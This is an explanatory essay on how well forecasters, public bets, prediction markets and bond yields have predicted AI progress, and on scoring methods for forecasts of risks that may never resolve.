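Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster's score on a question about the exact horizon on 31 December therefore depends on luck with the measurement as well as foresight. A question about the doubling time would be a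 fairer test.

METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Their new tests included work whose quality a computer cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Forecasters who underestimated AI have so far done so mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

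### A mathematics problem and its fine print

The largest miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd describes as "woefully off" his own forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

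Other forecasters were less surprised. In December 2024, when 225 people had answered Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, their combined forecast was 40%.

Experts and superforecasters on the expert panel both gave a median chance of about 20% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel's research, gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 therefore cannot count by the end of 2027.

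Mayland's 2% should earn an almost perfect score, even though OpenAI published its solution more than a year before the deadline. If Todd's 7% answered the same question, he will also score very well for a forecast he considers a failure. Mayland's reading of the rules was honest and skilful, but anyone who sees "2% by 2027" without the definition will misjudge what he expected from AI.

Mayland says the biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. OpenAI, a rival, published its solution within a few months of the date Hassabis had implied. One good guess does not make company leaders reliable, but Todd finds that, in general, their predictions for the next six months typically came true within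 six to eighteen months, although they were mostly the only group to expect too much.

The people with the strongest motive to exaggerate may therefore have been closer to the truth than disinterested people with excellent records. But Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which statements to include and has argued since March 2025 that progress would be fast. Executives' remarks also seldom come with the kind of definition Mayland studied, so they are easier to count as correct afterwards.

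### Did the misses change later forecasts?

These errors look honest. Panel members had nothing obvious to gain from predicting slow progress, and those who have explained their mistakes describe ordinary reasoning errors. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the recent faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the old one. He also expected a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% to go from 10% to 12% later, when steady progress would have meant another doubling, from 10% to 20%. Rewarding honesty does not correct such mistakes.

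The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its 2022 tournament in September 2025, but publishing the misses did not prevent new ones. Two months later it asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though the institute notes that 33% was five problems out of fifteen and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The following spring, the panel's time-horizon forecasts again matched the older, slower trend.

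Experts and superforecasters on the panel have slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panel members how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, 8 the technology of a century and 9 the technology of a millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

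The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts, but they now expect faster progress on at least one measure. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

It is harder to tell whether forecasts of AGI have responded to evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date given by AI researchers moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one conducted in 2023. The paper leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or had followed an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. In the panel's spring survey, the median expert gave 2050 as the year in which most panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they ever do.

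Some individuals have changed their forecasts quickly and in public. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest's survey and now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

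METR's November figure of roughly 40 hours falls between her two forecasts, although the new set of tasks makes the figures hard to compare. Forecasters have underestimated AI, but adjusting every new forecast upwards could overshoot if they have already corrected for this.

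## What have bets on AI shown?

The panellists who underestimated AI lost little except some reputation. Other people who argue about AI in public have bet money on their predictions, in their own names and under written terms. Most of the bets are small, but several have ended, and the losers have explained what they got wrong.

### Sceptics who changed their minds

In 2022 a forum post gave a better than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from becoming extremely dangerous. Two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached before 2026, and two people accepted. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones. Four were test results, such as 90% on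 the MATH benchmark and a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The others were an enormous training run, a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both with more than two years to go. Barnett explained on Manifold that he had underestimated how fast AI would progress and had not thought hard about the milestones. If he had extended past trends, he would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

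Both men later bet on the other side of the argument. Barnett's opponent was the economist Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm and graded it a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. The two agreed in January 2023 that Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI Barnett chooses by 30 January 2029. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out an exam and substitute an older one.

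Three months later GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, where an A starts at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he had expected a C that year and a B within three years, and that base rates "have clearly failed me". He did not concede the bet, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. Someone who knew only that the bet was still open would have wrongly assumed that he was still sceptical.

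In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Besiroglu $750 against $250 that AI would not, by 2030, write a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI must work without detailed guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt himself decides whether the paper is good enough.

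By February 2026 Litt expected to lose. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he had misjudged even existing models, and that the error had affected the mood of his comments more than their content. He conceded in August, after OpenAI announced that its model Astra had produced new results on several long-standing problems. No AI had yet written the paper the bet required, but he thought one would very soon.

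Litt said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had been wrong to expect slower progress and to assume that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models were doing excellent work in a small part of mathematics, and their enormous knowledge made up for skills they still lacked. Litt could have kept his $750 until 2030 in the hope of winning, as Caplan did with his $500.

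The blogger Scott Alexander won a bet about AI image generators against a reader called Vitor, after first claiming victory too early. In June 2022 the generators could not reliably put the right objects in the right places, and Vitor doubted that this would soon change. They agreed on five prompts, including "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Alexander would win $100 if, on 1 June 2025, the best available model could draw at least three of the five correctly, with ten attempts at each. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts that he declared victory after three months, but readers objected, and a team of professional image labellers credited him with only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 the same team credited him with two. By the deadline, ChatGPT had drawn all five, and the judge both men had named at the start agreed that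 Alexander had won.

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for doubting AI companies' promises, has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. It runs until the end of 2027 and covers ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of them by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

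The odds in each bet imply a break-even probability of AI succeeding, at which neither side expects to gain. The table also includes an August 2026 bet on economic growth, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives its terms.

| Sceptic v. optimist | Stakes | Break-even chance | Who or what decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu v. two forum members | Even | 50% | Seven milestones | Sceptics conceded, 2023 |
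| Vitor v. Alexander | $100 v. $100 | 50% | Agreed judge | Alexander won, 2025 |
| Caplan v. Barnett | $500 v. $500 | 50% | Caplan, with appeal | Runs to 2029; Caplan expected in 2023 to lose |
| Marcus v. Brundage | $2,000 v. $20,000 | 91% | Panel of judges | Runs to the end of 2027 |
| Litt v. Besiroglu | $750 v. $250 | 25% | Litt | Litt conceded, 2026 |
| Moll and Ho v. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | $240,000 v. $60,000 | 20% | Official US statistics | Runs to the end of 2033 |

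In all three bets that have ended, the person who expected slower progress lost. This is a small sample, and people choose which bets to publicise, but the panels of scored forecasters also underestimated progress over the same years.

### What the terms settled and what they left out

A bet needs a deadline, a definition of what counts as winning, and someone to apply that definition. The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill worked out most of the terms of the growth bet in public over two days. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person is ever at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from deep recessions. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems, and to wait for a later official estimate if the figure falls between 14.5% and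 15.5%.

The judge is often one of the bettors. Litt was to decide whether he had lost, and Caplan grades the exams that could cost him $500. Caplan also points out in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that the terms of that bet, another on AI and economic growth, make him the judge in his own case. Such terms make sense only between people who expect each other to care about their reputations. In the $300,000 growth bet, neither side has given any of the money to a third party to hold, and the agreement calls the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

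The precise terms of a bet usually cover less than the disagreement behind it. Alexander and Vitor disagreed about whether AI could come to understand what it was drawing, and five correct pictures can't settle that, although Alexander takes his win as support for his view. One of Caplan's readers objected that passing exams has no economic value except to students who want to cheat. Remmelt and Marcus (no relation to Gary Marcus), two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, have bet on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business, so a collapse in share prices alone would not count.

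Marcus and Brundage kept the bigger question but made the terms less precise. Their judges must decide what counts as a "Pulitzer-caliber" book or an "Oscar-caliber" screenplay, and may consult anyone and take months to do so. Marcus and Brundage have already had to narrow one task, which was to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that build on material already in computer libraries.

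### Reading beliefs from odds, and from refusals

Like the price of a contract, the odds of a bet only set a limit on what each side believes. By accepting 10 to 1 odds, Brundage showed that he put the chance of AI managing eight tasks at 91% or more, if money was his only consideration. Marcus showed only that he put it below 91%, so he could still have thought AI would probably succeed. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

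Brundage was not betting only for money either. He and his opponent both promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In the growth bet, MacAskill's winnings would also go to charity. His side would win only if a country had suddenly become much richer, when an extra $100,000 might matter less to a winner. People who expect to need money less if they are right have a reason to demand better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, so MacAskill's side may put the chance of explosive growth well above 20%.

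In a 2021 post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan argues that bets make people say what they mean and make mistakes cost more, and that a long winning record is a good sign of judgement. He adds that anyone who refuses every bet knows "deep down" that they don't know what they are talking about. He has written an oath for people who agree, which commits them, when challenged, to bet on their words, refine them or take them back. Metaculus quotes the oath in announcing a set of questions about his wagers. Caplan has also found a way to bet on the end of the world, by paying the pessimist in advance.

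His colleague Tyler Cowen replies that anyone with real foresight should be making a fortune in financial markets. Caplan answers that somebody can be right about unemployment without knowing anything that share prices don't already reflect, and can still profit by betting against a person who disagrees. That seems right, but beating individuals is an easier test than beating a market. When Caplan wrote the post, he was about to win his 22nd bet out of 22. One reader pointed out that he tends to bet at even odds that things will stay much as they are, which wins nearly every time until something big changes. He started from the same assumption about AI, and GPT-4 proved him wrong within three months. His long record of winning bets was therefore a poor guide to how well he would predict AI, as the superforecasters' long record of accurate political forecasts had been for them.

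The economist Scott Sumner objects to treating a refusal to bet as evidence that someone doubts their own forecast. Before the 2024 election he publicly gave Trump a 75% chance of winning, when betting markets had him at 60–65%, but he did not bet. He explains on Econlib that a small win wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account, that he would feel bad about taking $50 from a friend, and that he couldn't trust a stranger to pay. A large bet would also risk his wife's money, and she would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars on politics. He also expected that if he accepted one challenge, hostile readers would send him many more, often too vague to settle.

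Sumner's reasons apply to some refusals better than others. Vivek Wadhwa and Gary Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to a bet over his statements about human-level AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk took up neither offer. He could afford to lose, but he may not have wanted the bother or seen any reason to give a critic attention, so his silence is weak evidence that he doubted his prediction. The deadline and the sum still made the prediction easy to check afterwards.

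None of the other bettors risked ruin either, and two of the losers paid years before they had to. That fits a concern for reputation better than Tabarrok's idea of a bet as a tax. The money made it possible for someone to lose the argument, but the readers watching probably did more than the money to make the losers honest about losing.

### Insiders betting on AI companies

Prediction markets involve larger sums and many anonymous traders, so reputation counts for much less. Traders can bet on when a company will release its next model or whether its chief executive will keep his job, which are questions that people working at the company know the most about.

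OpenAI dismissed an employee accused of insider trading on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 Wired report that Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told staff the person had used confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

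Polymarket records trades on a public ledger under wallet addresses instead of names. The financial data company Unusual Whales searched it for bets on OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, based on the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from it again.

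These patterns suggest insider trading but don't prove it. A newcomer can make a large, lucky bet, and one person can open many wallets, so 60 wallets may belong to far fewer than 60 people. But similar cases keep appearing. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), US prosecutors charged a Google employee in May 2026 with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for on Google.

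Robin Hanson, who designed the market that the Good Judgment Project tested, says of insiders that "you want them trading", because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions (Hong 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a company releases its model by a certain date costs 20 cents, and an employee knows that the release is a few days away. She buys 10,000 contracts, which pushes the price up to 60 cents. If she pays 40 cents on average, she makes $6,000, and everyone else can see from the more accurate price that a release is likelier than they thought, even if the company's spokesman is hinting at a delay.

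But until she has finished buying, she has a reason to keep quiet, and even to encourage the rumour of a delay, because both keep the contracts cheap. A manager who sets the release date is more strongly tempted. He could buy the contracts and then release the model in time to collect, whether or not the safety tests were finished. Other traders lose money to both of them, and if enough of those traders quit, the market price will be less informative.

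Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for insiders who know something but can't change it, and for facts that the public needs. A 40-hour warning that OpenAI would launch a browser was of little use to anyone but gamblers. A price that fell because employees knew their company was going to break a safety promise would be much more useful, though those employees would be risking their jobs by betting.

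### Bettors who can move the result

Some betting markets on AI depend on a public ranking. Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) pays out on whichever model tops Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anyone who can sway enough votes could therefore change which bets win.

An anonymous forum user claimed to have made thousands of dollars by using a script to vote for models he had bet on. The leaderboard's operators answered that they had defences against such votes, but did not say that they had caught his, so outsiders can't tell from this exchange whether the votes worked. The incentive exists, though. Polymarket showed $1.81 million of trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June, although traders had put only about $8,000 into the market on 20 June. Votes that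 won a bet would also mislead anyone who uses the ranking to choose a model, adding to the flaws leaderboards already have.

Manipulation of this kind seems to happen where researchers have looked for it. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports on about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on the price of bitcoin. Traders repeatedly bought or sold bitcoin heavily on another exchange in the last seconds before a contract settled. The researchers estimate that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months. Moving the price of bitcoin even for a few seconds costs money, unlike voting on a leaderboard, which is free to anyone who gets past its defences.

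Companies and exchanges have responded mainly with bans. OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, and a spokesperson said in February that this includes prediction markets. Fortune (2026) reports that in late March Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against betting by people who can influence the outcome. Kalshi also bans insider trading and manipulation. It checks every customer's identity and reports all trades to the federal regulator each day. It told ABC News that it had opened more investigations in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it opened over 200.

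Kalshi has an interest in appearing strict while Congress considers a crackdown, and a count of investigations does not show how many insiders went undetected. Its screening also works best when lists of insiders are public. For example, it compares customers' names with official records of paid campaign staff, but AI companies do not publish the names of everyone who knows a release date. Polymarket's ban on people who can shape the outcome is even harder to apply to a market that depends on Chatbot Arena, where anyone, including traders, can vote.

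## What can be staked on a risk that may never be settled in time?

Caplan, Litt and the traders on Polymarket all bet on outcomes that somebody could check in time to pay the winner. Bets on the largest claims about AI cannot be settled in time. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be alive to collect on a bet that predicted it, and a forecast about the year 2100 will resolve after most of today's forecasters have died.

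A score that only survivors receive is worse than no score, because it rewards people for denying the risk. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, imagines a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her when the quarter ends. He can pay her only if the firm survives, so she does best to report no risk. The Brier score has the same flaw for forecasts of extinction. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is p and reports q would normally expect a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The first term applies only if extinction happens, when nobody will be left to impose the penalty. That leaves the second term, which she minimises by reporting zero, even if she thinks p is 90%.

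Forecasters still have an incentive to understate the risk of a catastrophe that would spare some people, though a weaker one than if it would kill everyone. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, and that she would be half as likely to receive her score after a disaster as without one. Her best report is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%.

A proper scoring rule can work even if organisers don't check every answer. Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether ten studies will replicate when there is a chance that somebody will repeat at least one. The rule stops working when the chance of checking depends on the outcome, as it does with extinction.

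Reputation can't do much here either, even over the very long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. They therefore gave survival probabilities of 94% and 99%, a ratio of only 1.05. If people are still alive in 2100, that alone would give historians almost no reason to prefer one group's judgement.

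### When the sceptic pays first

Caplan got round the problem by paying the pessimist in advance. He explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he sent $100 in early 2017 to Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

The two men defined the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if a catastrophe has killed nearly everyone. He also wins if a person in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, though nobody would be left to pay him. If either man dies, his heirs inherit the claim or the debt.

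In financial terms, the bet is a loan. Doubling money in 13 years takes a yearly return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5%, and the adjustment for inflation makes that a real interest rate (a rate above inflation). Caplan says he sees it mainly as a bet that real rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky.

The price of the loan is therefore weak evidence of what either man believes. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129 by 2030, so he would come out ahead on average as long as he put the chance of not being repaid below 35%. At 5%, that limit falls to about 6%. The price is even weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. He wouldn't have to repay a bank either if the world ended, so whether he thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%, Caplan's loan was a better deal only if a bank would have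 charged him more than 5.5% a year above inflation.

Yudkowsky wanted more from the bet than cheap credit. Its terms oblige Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would much rather the world survived and was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities".

In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who also fears extinction from AI, took $250 from Caplan and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Caplan (2026) notes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he will double his money in less than four years. That is a real interest rate of more than 19% a year, which few people with good credit would agree to pay. Colbourn presumably either could not borrow more cheaply or wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said. In the second case, his reputation is a larger part of the stake than the $250.

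### Reading beliefs from debts and interest rates

Caplan adds that he has never met anyone who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years before AI kills everyone, though he thinks people who took that view seriously "obviously would". His point has some force against anyone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years, but much less against someone who puts the chance at 30%, because she still has a 70% chance of having to repay. Banks also seldom lend large sums for fifteen years without security. And a person who thinks she can help prevent the disaster may care more about having a career and a good reputation if humanity survives than about spending more beforehand if it doesn't.

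*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies a similar argument to whole markets. It considers two possible outcomes of advanced AI, world economic growth above 30% a year and human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher interest, so either expectation should raise long-term real interest rates. The effect on share prices is less clear, because growth might raise them while the prospect of extinction would lower them.

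The simplest version of the theory, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of death + (γ × growth),

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it is 31%. To check that growth and interest rates really move together, Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasters' expectations in 89. They found that higher expected growth did go with higher long-term real rates.

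Real rates have been far below 31%. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong. Halperin gave an update in March 2026 in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest for at least two decades but still within its normal historical range. He thinks this rules out confident expectations of explosive growth soon, but concedes that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect this way.

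A moderate risk of extinction is also hard to detect in interest rates. A bond is worth 10% less to a buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead before it repays. On a thirty-year bond, that discount adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly yield. Even a 50% chance adds only 2.3 points. A rate of 2.75% is therefore evidence that near-certainty of doom is not widespread, but traders could share the experts' 6% estimate without visibly affecting the rate.

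It is also hard to profit from correcting the price. A trader who foresees extinction in 2035 could bet that long-term bonds will fall, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her and rates rise while she is alive to spend the money. If most people save as usual until the end, that never happens. Her chances are better if AI first brings several years of unusually fast growth or obvious danger, because rates might then rise before the disaster. The price of a long-term bond therefore partly reflects what traders expect other traders to believe in a few years, and is less informative about extinction itself.

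Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If much of the growth came as, say, new treatments that added decades of healthy life, some people might save more to afford them.

Bond yields around the release of new AI models do not fit the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

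Under the standard model, each release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or limitless abundance, which would be a strange reaction to news of faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI might go mainly to shareholders, so the households that buy safe bonds would expect to be poorer. Rich people who gain from AI might save most of the money, which would raise demand for safe assets. AI might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't say which explanation is right. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but if good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates are poor evidence that investors expect little from it.

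### Paying people to predict one another

Another approach scores each forecaster against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate and asking everyone the same question, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers pay each forecaster according to how close she came to the other team's median answer, and she learns her score within days.

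If a forecaster expects the other team to be skilled and hard-working, her best guess at their answer should be her best guess at the truth. But people may settle on an easier answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. Serious research would lead each of them to 500 million, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and zero takes no effort. If all three say zero, none of them gains by being the only one to change their answer. The lazy solutions disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and that anyone who does the work will reach the same number. The second condition is a strong assumption for AI risk, since people who have studied the arguments for years still disagree by a factor of ten or more.

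The best test of the method used questions with answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. A second competed for the same prizes by getting closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The rest could win $100 only by lottery. Karger and colleagues measured each person's error relative to the lottery group, with lower numbers better:

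| Group | Median error, main measure | Median error, full range of each forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prize by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked as well as rewarding accuracy directly, and both beat the lottery. On the second measure, which also covered how uncertain people said they were, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better.

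Participants had good reason to treat the superforecasters' answers as a stand-in for the truth, since superforecasters earn that label on questions that resolve. Lehmann points out that this differs from the proposed method, in which two similar groups predict each other. The test shows that people can use the answers of a panel with a proven record as their target, but no panel has such a record on extinction.

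In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues say the resulting policy advice holds up in hindsight. Convergence alone is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, because the teams had a reason to converge whether or not they were right.

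The main objection is that the method rewards agreement, and rewards truth only when other people can be expected to have found it. An expert who thinks the chance of extinction is 6% and knows that superforecasters usually say 1% should answer 1% if her pay depends on matching them. The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Lehmann describes a game in which two players win points by giving the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", since her partner is unlikely to know the species. An employee who knew about a safety problem inside an AI company would have the same reason to leave it out of her forecast.

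Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make private knowledge rarer. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. That works for an obscure article that anybody might find, but a company secret is different because each outsider's chance of discovering it may be close to zero. Forecasters could also collude with friends on the other team, though the organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

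### The truth serum and markets without an outcome

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that does not favour the majority answer. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She earns more when her answer is *surprisingly* common, meaning more common than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. People who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and people who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Everyone also loses about 0.03 for predicting the shares wrongly, so the people who said yes still score higher, even though they were the minority.

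Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high has one more reason than a sceptic to expect others to share that belief, so she expects the group to underestimate how many people will answer "yes". This argument requires a large group with the same background assumptions, and it makes honesty the best choice only if the others are honest too. Under the Brier score, other people's reports make no difference.

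A third design keeps the prediction market but removes the event. In the version by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with some small probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If that probability is 2%, for example, the market lasts 50 forecasts on average. Everyone except the final few, who receive a flat fee, earns or loses money according to whether she moved the forecast closer to the last one. If the final forecast is r, someone who changed the figure from a to b receives a multiple of

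r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

If the score is multiplied by $1,000, a forecaster who raises the estimate from 10% to 20% gains about $85 if the last forecast is 25% and loses about $37 if it is back at 10%.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's contribution and has her own evidence, so her forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting while the others are honest. The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly, starts with the same beliefs and has evidence that is independent of everyone else's once the truth is fixed. But forecasters of AI risk start with very different beliefs and read many of the same papers. If they shared a mistake, later forecasters would repeat it and the market would pay people for making it.

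Field evidence on all these methods is thin. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and found the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". He advises against using them yet in science, policy or business, mainly because participants rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. Some results are encouraging. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Prelec's method made answers to online surveys more honest. Lehmann describes a 2025 study of unlikely events in which scoring people against the crowd's combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. But researchers can't measure accuracy on questions that never resolve, which are the ones these methods are meant for.

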